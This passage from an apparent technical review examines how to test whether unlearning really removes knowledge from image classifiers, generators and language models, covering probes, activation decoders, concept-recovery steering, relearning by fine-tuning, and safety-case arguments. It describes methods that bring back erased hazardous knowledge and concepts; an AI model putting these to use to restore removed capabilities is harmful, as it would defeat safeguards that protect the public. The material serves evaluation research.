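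With one CIFAR-100 class, the gap is reversed, so the formula's result of 0.73 for SalUn is meaningless. These scores are also noisy, because they come from only five classes with 100 test pictures each, and the original's score had a standard deviation of about 12 points across classes.

When ten CIFAR-100 classes are removed, the gap has the expected sign again. CIFAR-100 sorts its classes into groups of five related ones, and Gao and colleagues removed two whole groups at a time. A model trained without one kind of fish can still learn about fish from the other four, but without all five it probably has fewer useful features for telling them apart. That would explain why the never-trained model's score falls as the removed set gets larger.

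The last row therefore gives the clearest evidence against the edits. The never-trained model scores only 30% there, while both methods score much closer to the original. NegGrad+ looks thorough on one CIFAR-10 class but poor on 20 Tiny-ImageNet classes, so the first result alone isn't enough to judge it.

A simpler probe can also widen the gap between the original and never-trained models. Gao and colleagues averaged the activations for each class and assigned each test picture to the class with the nearest average. For one CIFAR-10 class, this identified 94.0% of the forgotten pictures in the original model and 47.1% in the never-trained model. SalUn scored 93.7% and NegGrad+ 52.0%, which gives excess recovery of about 0.99 and 0.11. With this probe, SalUn's result hardly changes, but NegGrad+ goes from scoring below the never-trained model to slightly above it.

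### How the output can change without the features

Gao and colleagues also explain how a class can vanish from the output and stay readable. Late in training, a classifier's activations for each class gather tightly around their average, $\mu_k$. The final layer's weights for that class, $w_k$, point in the same direction, so pictures of the class get a high score. If the averages stay fixed while the developer reverses training on class $k$, the best solution for the final layer is

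$$w_k = -(1-\gamma)\,\mu_k, \qquad 0<\gamma<1$$

The weights for the forgotten class now point directly away from it, so its pictures get the lowest score of all. No other part of the model has to change for this to happen.

To test whether this was enough in practice, the team let the editing methods change only the final layer. SalUn still reduced accuracy on the forgotten CIFAR-10 class to 0%, and the edited model classified 93.4% of the other pictures correctly, compared with 93.2% when SalUn could change the whole network. The usual output tests don't distinguish the two edits, but the restricted one leaves the activations, and so the probe's score, unchanged.

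The proposed remedy fixes each $w_k$ to the class average, so that an edit can't succeed just by changing the direction of the weights. This made forgetting harder. After SalUn's edit, the model still named the forgotten class correctly 78.1% of the time. UNSIR, which damages the model with noise and then repairs it on the remaining classes, had the best result. It reduced accuracy on the forgotten class to 12.9% at the output and 31.2% with the probe, and lowered accuracy on the other classes by about two points.

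Gao and colleagues count it as progress when a probe scores lower than on a never-trained model, which makes sense if the aim is to hide the class from probes. But the resulting model doesn't match a never-trained one, and excess recovery here is about −2.8. A network that is unusually bad at separating only horses may even reveal which class the developer removed.

### The same dataset with a much lower baseline

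Yong and colleagues ran a similar probe on CIFAR-10. Their original model scored 98.2% and their never-trained model scored 45.1%, about 32 points below Gao and colleagues' never-trained model.

| Edited model | Probe, forgotten class | Probe, other classes | Excess recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCRUB | 46.0% | 98.1% | 0.02 |
| SSD | 70.2% | 97.4% | 0.47 |
| Amnesiac | 74.7% | 97.5% | 0.56 |
| POUR-P | 83.4% | 98.1% | 0.72 |
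| UNSIR | 54.2% | 23.9% | 0.17 |

All five models scored 0% on the forgotten class at the output. UNSIR's low probe score is weak evidence of selective removal, because the edit also badly damaged the other classes. POUR-P was designed to erase the class from the activations, but surprisingly, probes recover the most information about the class from this model.

Several differences between the two studies could explain the baselines. Yong and colleagues removed only airplanes, but in the other study the never-trained score had a standard deviation of only 4.6 points across classes. Yong and colleagues started their models from weights trained on CIFAR-100, which should have given the models more general features and a higher baseline. Going by the paper's definitions, they also scored the probe on pictures used to train it, which should raise scores.

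The probe's training is a more likely cause. Yong and colleagues gave it ten passes through the data with a small step size, which may not have been enough to learn a class that the features didn't already separate. Accuracy on the other nine classes also supports this explanation. In the experiment by Gao and colleagues, it fell from 94.7% at the never-trained model's own output to 90.5% with the probe, as one would expect if the probe had begun to mistake some examples of those classes for the tenth. In the experiment by Yong and colleagues, it fell by only half a point.

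Raw probe scores from different papers are therefore hard to compare. SCRUB, which trains a copy of the model to disagree with the original on the forgotten class, scored 46.0% in one study and 74.8% in the other. Its excess recovery is close to zero in both (0.02 and −0.15) because each team compared it with a never-trained model put through the same probe.

SCRUB also shows that an edited model can get a good probe result and still differ from a never-trained one. Yong and colleagues measured how similarly two models arrange the same pictures in their activations, on a scale from 0 to 1. For pictures of airplanes, never-trained models averaged 0.80 with each other, and SCRUB averaged 0.52 with them. SCRUB's arrangement is clearly unusual, but that isn't evidence that the model still knows about airplanes.

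### Decoding answers from a language model

For a language model, the target is often a fact, which a yes-or-no probe can't output. Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, trained decoders that turn activations into words. (Wei and colleagues' paper on related facts has the same main title.) A language model normally turns activations into words once, after its last layer. The team copied that final step for each layer, trained each copy to produce the removed answers, and left the rest of the model unchanged.

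The tests covered edited models on invented authors from TOFU, BBC news and the biology questions from WMDP. In most cases, the decoders recovered more of the removed material from the middle or late layers than the models gave in their answers. On a news question about the year Paul O'Grady hosted a stag party for Elton John and David Furnish, three edited models answered 2004, 2000 and 2001. Decoders at layer 28 gave the correct answer, 2005, for all three.

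RMU had seemed to withstand linear probes, but the decoders recovered more from its edited model's activations than from those of two rival methods. This was despite the RMU model scoring lower on the multiple-choice version of the biology questions, at 31.2% compared with about 42% for the other two. A model can therefore fail multiple-choice questions while its activations still support a written answer.

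It is less clear whether the decoders read the answers from the activations or learned them in training. The decoders are large, and for Llama-2-7B the final step multiplies 4,096 activations by a matrix of about 131 million weights, with one row for each of 32,000 tokens. The team trained the decoders on 80% of the questions about the removed material and scored them on the other 20%. They say they split the data by question, not by author.

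TOFU's 400 removed questions cover 20 authors, with 20 questions each. If the split was random, a decoder was trained on roughly 16 questions per author and tested on the other four. Those 16 answers can easily reveal an author's genre, home or background. Feng and colleagues had found that training a model on some TOFU questions improves its answers to others, even if the model had not been trained on those authors before. A decoder that was trained on 16 of the authors and could answer questions about the remaining four would be much stronger evidence.

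Only 20 of the 100 news questions were left for scoring, so each was worth five percentage points. A decoder may also be able to answer some of them from general knowledge. For example, Llama-2 could have learned from many other sources that Elton John and David Furnish entered a civil partnership in December 2005, and a decoder could infer the year of the stag party from that.

The study compares the edited models with the original but not with a model that was never trained on the target, which would have been easy to include for two of the three targets. The team taught existing models about the authors and the news, so they could have trained the same decoders on those models before that teaching. For biology, a tester could use the filtered models that O'Brien and colleagues trained, together with their unfiltered counterpart. Without these comparisons, the decoders show that text about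 the target can be produced from the activations, but not how much of that information the activations contained.

Reisizadeh and colleagues also propose an editing method, PARS, that trains a model to defeat such decoders. They write in the introduction that it forgets TOFU perfectly by their main measure, but its score in the results table is 13.0, against 15.6 for the next best method and 26.7 for the original, so the improvement is modest.

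### Probing for memorised text

Rupa and Andy (2026), in *Probe-Geometry Alignment*, designed their probe to address the risk that it might learn the answer from its training data. They studied passages that small language models recite word for word, such as the opening of the MIT software licence. A probe that compares one memorised passage with one paraphrase is always perfect, because the words differ. They therefore trained the probe on all the pairs except one and tested it on the remaining pair. It can succeed only by detecting something that memorised passages have in common.

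They also measured how well the same procedure separates two sets of paraphrases, neither of which the model has memorised, and subtracted the result:

$$\text{gap} = \text{accuracy(memorised vs paraphrase)} - \text{accuracy(paraphrase vs second paraphrase)}$$

The gap averaged 0.32 over the layers of Pythia-70M, a model with 70 million weights, but a random network with the same architecture had an average gap of 0.19. The two networks differed more in the later layers. In the last layer, the trained model's gap was 0.24, while the random network's had fallen to about −0.04.

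A random network can't have memorised anything, so part of the gap must come from wording. The licence begins by granting permission while the paraphrase begins by denying it, and a probe could detect such patterns across pairs. When Rupa and Andy matched the vocabulary of the two sides, accuracy on new pairs fell to between 59% and 73%.

A further test compared 30 passages from Pythia's training data that the model continues almost perfectly with passages it continues badly. The probe's accuracy reached 96.5%. It may be detecting memorisation, but it may also be detecting how predictable the text is, since 28 of the 30 passages came from GitHub, where boilerplate is common.

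A positive probe result means that the model's activations for a text resemble its activations for other texts it has memorised, but the words may still be unrecoverable.

One of their experiments does include a never-trained model. They took a tiny model that had memorised nine invented secrets and trained it to imitate a model never trained on them. The imitator stopped reciting the secrets and predicted other text almost exactly as well as before. The probe scored 0.92 on the imitator and at most 0.66 on the model it imitated. Because both models went through the same test, that difference is good evidence of a trace of the secrets in the imitator.

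### When a probe scores below chance

Rupa and Andy also trained a model to hide the memorised passages from the probe. At the last layer, a new probe then got every left-out passage wrong. An auditor who looked only at the score, 0%, might conclude that nothing was left. But a probe that is always wrong becomes always right if one reverses its answers. They recommend reporting

$$\max(\text{accuracy},\, 1-\text{accuracy})$$

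which gives 100% here.

That may go too far in the other direction. Let $d_i$ be the difference between the activations for passage $i$ and for its paraphrase. If the training has removed the shared part of these differences, they add up to zero over all $n$ pairs. Leaving out pair $j$ then gives the probe an average difference of

$$\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i\neq j} d_i = -\frac{d_j}{n-1}$$

which points the wrong way for exactly the passage that the probe has to judge. A probe based on average differences would put each left-out passage and its paraphrase in the wrong order, even if memorised passages no longer had anything in common. To find out which explanation is right, a tester could use memorised passages that played no part in the training.

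The correction also makes weak results look strong in small samples. With seven passages, a probe that has no information about the labels averages about 0.66 after correction. The unedited Pythia-70M and three of the four models edited with standard unlearning methods all scored 0.93 at the last layer. With shuffled labels, the best of five layers scores at least 0.93 about 5% of the time. The comparison isn't exact, because choosing the best layer makes a high score more likely, but these scores alone are weak evidence.

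Hiding the passages from one probe also doesn't hide them from others. Rupa and Andy's training targeted the activations at the last token of each passage, but a linear probe that averaged the activations over all tokens still scored 0.91 to 0.96 in the middle layers. When they extended the training to those averages, that probe fell to 0.55 at layer three. The best nonlinear probe still reached 0.79 there, and a linear probe was back at 0.93 by the last layer. LEACE has the same weaknesses.

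### Readable and used

A model doesn't necessarily use what a probe can read. Yong and colleagues give a simple construction. Take a never-trained classifier with final layer $W$ and find a direction $z$ for which $Wz=0$. Then add $z$ to the activations of every airplane:

$$W(h+z) = Wh + Wz = Wh$$

The model's answers stay exactly the same, but a probe can now pick out the airplanes by looking for $z$. Reisizadeh and colleagues prove a version of this for language models. If moving the activations along a direction changes the scores of all possible next words by the same amount, the activations can carry any amount of information along that direction without affecting which word the model picks.

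These results show what is possible, not what edits actually do. To find out whether a model uses a direction, somebody has to change it and see what happens to the output. Rupa and Andy did this at layer four of Pythia-70M, where their probe worked best. They removed the component along the probe's direction $w$ (scaled to length 1):

$$h' = h - (h\cdot w)\,w$$

The gap at that layer fell from 0.64 to 0.16, but the model kept reciting. The probability of each memorised token fell by no more than about 11% on average. Later layers also rebuilt part of the pattern that the probe reads. The model evidently doesn't need this direction at this layer to recite, though it may rely on others that a different probe could read.

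Probe results can mislead in either direction about whether a capability has been removed. A developer who removes the direction a probe reads may leave the capability intact. A high probe score after an edit may also reflect information that no longer affects the model's output. That information still matters if an attacker can change the activations or train the model, because the attacker may be able to make it affect the output again.

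### Add the original model's direction

*What Remains After Concept Erasure?* (Shi, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tests whether image generators still respond to an erased concept when it is introduced through their activations. Its method, SAE-Audit, uses sparse autoencoders. These are small networks that express a layer's activations as a sum of a few patterns, called features, from a large learned dictionary. The researchers trained the autoencoders only on the original Stable Diffusion 1.4.

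They wrote pairs of prompts that differ in one word, such as "cat" and "dog", and measured which features responded to the difference. For each edit, they picked 30 features that responded strongly in the original and weakly in the edited model. From the original's values for these features they computed a direction $v$, and added it to the edited model's activations at every step of drawing:

$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

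The team used the same direction and strength $\alpha$ for every prompt and seed, and scored images of scenes they hadn't used to find the direction. As a control, they gave the same values to randomly chosen features. The table shows how often a detector found each concept, for six of the thirteen concepts and three of the six editing methods. Random features brought back these concepts in at most 6% of images.

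| Concept | Original model | ESD-x | ESD-u | UCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 100% | 74% | 10% | 76% |
| Bicycle | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Nudity | 91% | 71% | 48% | 59% |
| Seurat's style | 84% | 94% | 55% | 78% |
| Monet's style | 47% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Pikachu | 100% | 9% | 3% | 0% |

Shi and colleagues treat these results as exploratory. They ran each test with two rules for choosing where in the network to add the direction, and the table shows the better one. They had also looked at test-scene results while developing the method. When they fixed everything in advance and generated new images with the UCE-edited model, the detector found a cat in 7 of 48 (15%), compared with none of 48 for random features. That is below the 20-point margin they had set for counting a concept as recovered.

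Detectors can also overcount successes. Some images had cat fur but no cat, and the bicycle directions often filled the picture with repeated frames instead of the scene in the prompt. Three people judged a sample of images from the UCE-edited model and found a recognisable cat in the right scene in 10 of 20 images with the direction and 1 of 20 with random features.

The main difficulty is that the direction comes from the original model, which can represent cats. Shi and colleagues warn that both the dictionary and the direction carry information about the target. The edited model may have kept a weakened representation of cats, the direction may bypass the part that the edit changed, or the model may build a cat from the supplied information. In a separate check, the direction could make the concept appear even when the prompt didn't mention it.

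The test with random features shows that not just any push of this kind brings back the target. Directions for the wrong concept did so in only 4% of images on average, so the content of the direction matters. But it would matter under all three explanations, so this result doesn't distinguish between them.

The results do fit with how UCE works. It edits only the matrices through which the prompt enters the network, so a direction added to the activations can bypass the edit. Since the same direction works for different scenes and seeds, the details of each cat must come from the generator, as they do with a learned word. A generator trained on images of dogs and foxes but not cats might also supply many of those details.

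The zeros are no easier to interpret, because they can reflect the choice of features rather than thorough removal. None of the six methods let Monet's style come back through the 30 features, but a simpler direction, the average difference across all the activations, brought back the brushwork of both Monet and Van Gogh. In a comparison on cats, choosing features another way raised the number of images with a detected cat from 8 to 21 out of 48.

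This test also lacks a control, which would be a generator trained without cats and given the original generator's cat direction. The control may arrange its activations differently from the original, so the tester would first have to confirm that the original's directions for concepts the removal did not target, such as dogs, work in it.

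## Measure what it costs to train the capability back

Anyone who has a model's weights can train it further, and an attacker who downloaded them probably would. If a little training brings the capability back, the edit probably left much of it in place. Some researchers prefer this test because it doesn't depend on finding the right prompt or the right layer to probe. Lee, Foote and colleagues chose it in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) because further training has repeatedly been among the most effective ways to bring out supposedly unlearned knowledge.

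### Two learning curves

Further training also teaches. A generator that has never seen a tench will learn to draw one from enough pictures, so the tester has to train the edited model and a never-trained model in the same way and plot both scores against the amount of training. If $E(n)$ is the edited model's score on the target after $n$ steps, the cost of reaching a score $s$ is

$$n_E(s) = \min\{\,n : E(n) \ge s\,\}$$

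and $n_N(s)$ is the same quantity for the never-trained model. If $n_E$ is much smaller than $n_N$, something in the edited weights gives the model a head start. If the two curves coincide, the test has found no trace of the target.

*UnAct* (2026) reports results for image classifiers after five steps of training that included pictures of the forgotten class. Two edited models recognised 87.3% and 33.6% of that class, while a model that had been retrained without it recognised 0.0%.

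For language models, the effort of retraining is usually measured as the amount of text needed to match the original model's error on the target subject. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) measured this for biology in *Beyond Data Filtering*, using models with 254 million weights trained on English Wikipedia. Their own method, SGTM, confines what the model learns from biology articles to a small part of the network and then sets the weights in that part to zero.

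| Model | Biology text needed to match the original |
|---|---|
| Edited with RMU | 13 million tokens |
| Trained without biology articles | 85 million tokens |
| Trained without biology, medicine, chemistry or environment articles | 92 million tokens |
| SGTM | 92 million tokens |

The RMU model needed only about 15% as much text as the model trained without biology articles.

The ratio depends on which never-trained model the tester picks. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* ran a similar comparison for medicine on models with 1.8 billion weights. A model trained without medical documents needed 1.5 times as much text as the RMU model, while one trained on data with every word flagged as medical removed needed 13 times as much. The RMU model also started with a much higher error on medical text than the filtered models but improved almost immediately, so its score before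 retraining was a poor guide to how much retraining it needed. *DETER* (2026) also evaluates its method by how much training a model needs to catch up with an unfiltered one.

### Retrain on some facts and test on others

If the retraining material contains the answers, a tester can't easily tell whether it reminded the model of them or taught them. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) avoid this problem by splitting the facts meant to be removed into two sets. They retrain the edited model on one set and test it on the other, choosing facts so that knowing one doesn't help the model guess another. For example, knowing that Pac-Man came out in 1980 doesn't help it guess when Juan Carlos I became King of Spain. If the model gets the second set right after retraining on the first, the answers were probably still in its weights.

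Their definition of removal uses mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. If $\theta$ are the original weights, $U(\theta)$ the edited weights and $Y$ the answer to a question, the edit has removed the answer when

$$I(U(\theta);\,Y) = 0$$

For example, the World Health Organization dates from 1948. If it had dated from 1949 instead, the edited weights should differ only by chance.

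Deeb and Roger mainly tested Llama 3 with 8 billion weights. Their four datasets covered the years of twentieth-century events, MMLU questions from unrelated subjects, WMDP questions with the overlapping ones removed, and the birth years of invented people. They tested three edits meant to remove this knowledge, which were RMU, training on wrong answers, and gradient difference, which reverses training on the facts to forget while training normally on other text. In each run, they retrained the edited model on 628 multiple-choice questions and tested it on 157 others.

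The recovery rate was the edited model's accuracy after retraining divided by the original model's accuracy after the same retraining. For facts learned in pretraining, it was at least 88% for every method, as long as the edit had reduced the model's accuracy on other material by no more than 5%.

The 88% recovery rate counts the edited model's correct guesses, so it overstates excess recovery. Suppose the original model scores 80% and a never-trained model scores 30%. A recovery rate of 88% then means that the edited model scores 70.4%, so excess recovery is (70.4 − 30)/(80 − 30), or about 0.81, which is still most of the knowledge.

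The experiments included a control model only for the invented birthdays. This Llama model had never learned the birthdays, and it reached at most 31.2% accuracy after retraining, compared with about 25% for guessing. The real facts had no such control, even though Feng and colleagues found with TOFU that training on some questions can improve a model's guesses about others.

The results also differed for the birthdays, where RMU's recovery rate was still high but the other two edits stayed below 35%. If the original model scored close to 100%, a rate below 35% is roughly the never-trained model's level, and those two edits may really have removed the birthdays. Deeb and Roger suspect that facts added by fine-tuning are less deeply embedded and easier to remove. Tests on freshly taught facts, such as those about TOFU's invented authors, may therefore make an edit look more effective than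 it would on knowledge from pretraining.

The researchers deliberately hid knowledge in a model to check that the test could detect it. They taught the model birthdays by changing only the first half of its layers, then suppressed them by changing only the second half, so the information had to still be in the model. Accuracy on the birthdays fell from 98% to 35%, and retraining on other birthdays brought it back to 83%.

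A low score after retraining is weaker evidence that the facts are gone than a high score is that they remain. An edit might hide each fact in a different part of the network, and then retraining on some wouldn't bring back the rest. This test also doesn't suit skills such as programming, because practising half the exercises would help with the other half even if the skill had been removed.

### Training on loosely related text

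An attacker may have none of the removed material. In *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024) retrained edited models on general text based on public articles, after checking that the text didn't answer any of the test questions. GPT-4 rated the models' written answers to 70 WMDP questions from 1 to 10. Retraining raised the average score of a model edited by gradient ascent from 1.27 to 6.2.

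Part of that rise may come from better writing, because the edited model had produced garbled fragments and training on ordinary prose can make answers readable without restoring any facts. Another of their tests is less open to this objection. They made a model unlearn Harry Potter text, then retrained it on excerpts that never mention Hermione Granger. After light unlearning, the retrained model produced her name again in more than 70% of cases. Longer unlearning made the name harder to recover.

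In a small artificial test, they also had a model memorise and then unlearn lists of first names in which "Mark" sometimes came straight after "Anthony". They then retrained it on lists that stopped at "Anthony". When the pair had appeared seven times in the original lists, the model produced "Mark" again in 100% of the tests after the longest retraining. With three appearances it did so in 23%, and with one it never did. Strong links between two pieces of text evidently survived unlearning, even though it had lowered the probability of both.

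Hu and colleagues found that more closely related text worked better for training a capability back, and the later BLUR benchmark showed the same pattern. In *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) attribute much of BLUR's result to unequal training, because its sets of related text were larger and models trained on them for more steps. When they trained on every set for the same number of steps and took the best score reached during training, most of the advantage disappeared. On Harry Potter trivia, even "Lorem ipsum" filler text worked about as well as text about Harry Potter.

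In experiments on TOFU, the form of the retraining sentences mattered more than their subject. The edited models were tested on the full names of certain invented authors. In one comparison, retraining on other facts about those authors brought back none of the names, but retraining on questions that asked for other authors' full names brought back some within a few steps. Those questions contain nothing about the missing names, so the names must still have been in the weights. The edit may have mainly suppressed a way of answering. Rewording the material in many ways before unlearning it made the names harder to recover.

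*Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026) offers a possible mechanism. After an erasure, training on unrelated material consistently moved the weights along the same line the erasure had moved them along, which random drift alone wouldn't explain.

### Retraining image generators

Liu and Zhang tested two ways of bringing back ten objects that ESD or UCE had erased from Stable Diffusion 1.4. The first reverses ESD's training to strengthen the effect of the object's name, without using pictures. The second, DreamBooth, trains the generator on a few pictures of the object. The table shows the share of images in which a classifier recognised the object.

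| Edit | Original | After the edit | After reversed ESD | After DreamBooth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 74.9% | 0.5% | 76.7% | 47.0% |
| UCE | 74.9% | 11.2% | 48.8% | 58.3% |

When they timed the recovery of cassette players, every run took less than seven minutes on one graphics card.

Neither test has a control that was never trained on the concept, and DreamBooth especially needs one. Like a learned word, DreamBooth can teach a generator something new, so a generator trained without churches might do as well. Reversed ESD seems cleaner because it uses no pictures, but the paper is unclear about which generator supplies the training signal. The text describes the signal as coming from the edited generator, while the formula marks it with a different symbol from the edited weights. If the signal came from the unedited generator, the test would copy the concept back in.

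Erased concepts can also come back when nobody is trying to recover them. *Unstable Unlearning* (2024) describes generators that had the concept of an automobile erased but, after further fine-tuning, drew one when asked for an airplane. ESD, UCE and MACE all had this problem on at least one task, though SalUn appeared robust. *Erased but Recoverable* (2026) proposes testing separately for "erasure persistence", meaning that a concept stays suppressed after later fine-tuning.

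### Equal behaviour with different weights

Lee and colleagues asked what happens if an edit succeeds perfectly by the usual standard. They trained one small language model on English and Korean, and another on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to imitate the English-only model on text in both languages until their outputs were almost the same. As a control, they trained a randomly initialized network to imitate the English-only model.

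All three models now behaved alike, but when the team trained them on Korean, the formerly bilingual model learned it much faster than the other two. The imitator that had started as a random network learned at about the same rate as the never-trained model. The same happened with arithmetic, where the target was multiplication and division. Since both imitators had learned from the same outputs, the formerly bilingual one must have learned faster because of the weights it started with.

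A single training step shows how this is possible. If a model with outputs $f_\theta$ trains on example $x'$ with step size $\eta$, its output on another example $x$ changes by approximately

$$\Delta f_\theta(x) \approx -\eta\; J_\theta(x)\,J_\theta(x')^{\top}\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial f_\theta(x')}$$

The last factor, the error signal, depends only on the model's output, so it is the same for two models that behave identically. But $J_\theta$, which describes how the outputs respond to small changes in each weight, can differ between the two models. Training on one Korean example might improve thousands of other Korean predictions in one model and hardly any in the other. Tests of current behaviour measure $f_\theta$, so they can't detect this difference.

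To make edits more thorough, Lee and colleagues applied an ordinary unlearning method and then trained a randomly initialized network to imitate the edited model, a process called distillation. The new network picked up the visible behaviour but much less of the hidden ability. It relearned the target capability far more slowly than the edited model, and in some cases almost as slowly as a model trained on filtered data.

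Distilling into a fresh network takes a lot of computation, so the researchers also tried UNDO, a method that only partly damages the edited weights before distilling. At its strongest setting, UNDO matched the filtered model's resistance to relearning with 60% to 80% of the computation needed to retrain from scratch. The result was weaker on WMDP, which tests real hazardous knowledge. UNDO made it harder to train that knowledge back into Gemma-2-2B but lowered the model's MMLU score by 4.88% on average, and other methods offered a similar trade-off. The researchers think they distilled on too little text, equal to only 0.015% of the model's original training data.

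### Slow relearning without removal

A model can also be slow to relearn a capability even when it still has the knowledge. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (Luo, Lee and colleagues, 2026) trained small models on an artificial language with four levels of grammar rules, then fine-tuned them on text that used only half the rules. The models soon stopped using the other half, but a probe could still detect the structure those rules expressed.

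When the team trained the model on the full grammar again at that stage, it relearned the missing rules at the upper three levels much faster than a randomly initialized network learned them. It was slower at the lowest level, because a random network learns those simple rules almost at once, while the fine-tuned model first has to undo the suppression. After much longer fine-tuning, the internal representations faded too, and the model kept its advantage only at the top level. These relearning times come from a single run. The random network also has to learn the rest of the grammar, so it isn't quite the same control as a model that knows the rest but was never trained on the missing rules.

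### Read the recovered answers

A higher test score doesn't always mean that usable knowledge has come back. An informal experiment retrained six edited versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct on school mathematics problems. The RMU version's score on WMDP biology rose from 28.1% to 69.5%, close to the original model's 73.2%. Mathematics problems don't teach virology, so this looks like strong evidence that the knowledge was still stored in the model.

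The gradient-difference version also improved on biology, from 26.4% to 54.1%. But its MMLU score rose from 24.9% to 54.7%, so the training may have mostly repaired a broken model.

In the same experiment, the tester also tried to recover the capability by removing a direction from the models' activations, then examined the explanations the models gave for their answers. Among answers that changed after this edit, only 40% looked like real recovery for RMU and 47% for a variant of it. In the others, the explanation contradicted the chosen answer or didn't support it. The edit itself caused some of this incoherence, since even answers that had been right all along had sound explanations only 60% to 63% of the time. The samples were small, but a smaller check after the mathematics training found a similar pattern.

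### The result depends on the training

How much of a capability a model relearns depends on the training data, the settings and the amount of training, so a single result can't measure how hard relearning is. No model recovers anything after very little training, while even a model never trained on the target will learn it if training continues long enough. Testers should therefore publish the whole curve of performance against amount of training.

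More training doesn't always recover more of the capability. In one of Hu and colleagues' TOFU tests, recovery fell after about 40 steps. When Liu and Zhang tried to bring back golf balls with DreamBooth after UCE, the detection rate dropped from 68.5% to 15.0%. The answer format also matters. Hu and colleagues could easily restore an RMU model's multiple-choice answers but not its ability to complete sentences.

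Some edits aim to make retraining difficult. Deeb and Roger tested one of these, RepNoise, by retraining the edited model, and searched a wider range of training settings than they used elsewhere. They reached about the same accuracy as they did by retraining the original model. A narrower search might have suggested that the knowledge was gone.

The measured amount of training is only an upper limit on what is needed, because somebody may find a way to train the capability back with less. The same is true of the never-trained model, so a careless search on either model can distort the ratio between the two amounts. Lee and colleagues tried ten learning rates on every model and used the best one at each point on the curve.

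The training can also damage the comparison model. When the *UnAct* experiment used only one picture of the forgotten class per step, the retrained classifier's accuracy on the other classes fell to between 4.4% and 40.6% after 50 steps. The researchers drew no conclusion from those runs.

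## Choose the definition that fits the safety claim

People can retrain a model freely only if they have its weights, so a relearning test can settle a claim about a model that anyone can download, but it matters much less for a model that stays on the developer's servers. Before choosing among the four meanings of "removed", a developer has to say who will use the model, what they can do to it, and what harm the removal should prevent.

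### How safety cases use incapacity

In nuclear power, aviation and several other industries, companies justify a dangerous system with a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence. The argument covers "a given application in a given operating environment", according to a definition quoted in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), so it may fail in another setting.

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) describes four kinds of argument that an AI developer could make. In an inability argument, the developer claims that the model can't cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting. In a control argument, the developer claims that the model can't cause one given the restrictions around it. In a trustworthiness argument, the developer claims that the model wouldn't cause one even though it could. In a deference argument, the developer relies on the judgement of other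 AI systems that have proved credible.

An inability argument has to hold even if the developer lifts every restriction and publishes the weights. A red team lists ways an attacker could cause the harm. It then designs safe stand-in tasks, such as answering basic questions about bioweapons, and trains the model on demonstrations of them. The argument succeeds if the model still can't do the tasks and the training was good enough to bring out any ability it had. In *Safety case template for frontier AI*, Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) describe the condition as the system not being capable of the harm "even absent any safeguards".

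An edit to the weights might itself be a safeguard. Clymer and colleagues treat it as one, listing unlearning and data filtering under control arguments. In their version, the developer erases the dangerous facts, keeps checking whether the model has relearned them, and erases them again if it has. They rate this approach moderately strong at best, because many ways around a developer's controls, such as persuading a person to help, don't depend on special facts.

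Control arguments also assume that the weights are secure. While the developer keeps the weights, an edit can be one of several protections, so a weakness in it may be tolerable. After release, nobody can check every copy and erase the facts again. The developer then needs an inability argument, which depends mainly on how hard the facts are to relearn.

Such an argument is stronger with a margin of safety. An edited model has that margin if it fails at the dangerous questions and also at much simpler ones that lead up to them. The drawback is that the simpler questions are closer to the ordinary biology that customers want help with.

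*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) predicts that inability arguments will matter less in the long run, as models cross one danger threshold after another. Removal could keep an inability argument usable for longer in a single subject, such as virology, if the model's knowledge of that subject stays low while its general ability keeps rising. This only works as long as general ability can't make up for the missing knowledge.

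Public wording is often too vague to show which argument the speaker is making. Clymer and colleagues cite a proposed California bill under which developers would make a safety determination that "excludes hazardous capabilities". That phrase could describe a model that doesn't give out weapon recipes on request, or one that nobody could train to do so. Researchers' wording varies too. O'Brien and colleagues claim only "resistance" to retraining, which they measured. The claim that ESD makes weights safe to distribute would need similar measurements.

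### Compare people with and without the model

Goemans and colleagues measure danger by how much a model adds to what a person can already do. Their template covers cyberattacks, and each scenario names an attacker, a method and a target, such as a technical non-expert who looks for weaknesses in critical infrastructure. The model gives this person no "uplift" if its help doesn't raise them to the level of a cybersecurity apprentice or above. Testers should establish those levels by measuring how non-experts and apprentices do on the same tasks with only internet search.

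The comparison here is with a person who doesn't have the model. Comparing with a never-trained model instead tests whether the removal worked. The two comparisons can give different results, as these invented scores show. Each score is the share of tasks that non-experts complete with a search engine and the relevant papers.

| Help from | Subject A | Subject B |
|---|---|---|
| No model | 20% | 20% |
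| Never-trained model | 45% | 22% |
| Edited model | 45% | 27% |
| Original model | 60% | 32% |
| Excess recovery | 0 | 0.5 |
| Uplift from the edited model | 25 points | 7 points |

In subject A, the removal is perfect, but the edited model still more than doubles what people can do, because general reasoning and the papers are enough for many of the tasks. In subject B, half of the model's specific knowledge remains, but the model makes little difference to what people can do.

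Uplift trials need many participants. Suppose each person attempts one task and the tester wants an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 20% to 30%, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm. If $\bar p$ is the average of the two rates and $d$ is the difference between them, each group needs about

$$n \approx \frac{16\,\bar p\,(1-\bar p)}{d^2} = \frac{16 \times 0.25 \times 0.75}{0.1^2} = 300$$

people. Goemans and colleagues add that volunteers may not be as determined as real attackers, so the trial could understate the danger.

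The same comparison helps decide when reconstruction matters. Someone who gives an image generator a photograph of a church and gets the same photograph back has gained nothing. They do gain something if the generator turns one photograph of a real person into new sexual images of that person. Likewise, a user who pastes in a laboratory protocol and gets it back is no better off, but they may be if the model explains why a step keeps failing.

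Privacy is different, because someone who already has a record may want to know whether the developer had it too. If a model was trained on a clinic's patient records, confirming that a record was among them reveals that the person was a patient. Researchers call this membership inference. To infer membership from a picture generator, an attacker would have to show that it reproduces training pictures more accurately than similar new ones. Finding a seed that reproduces a picture isn't enough, since seeds also exist for pictures the generator wasn't trained on.

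### Four rival answers

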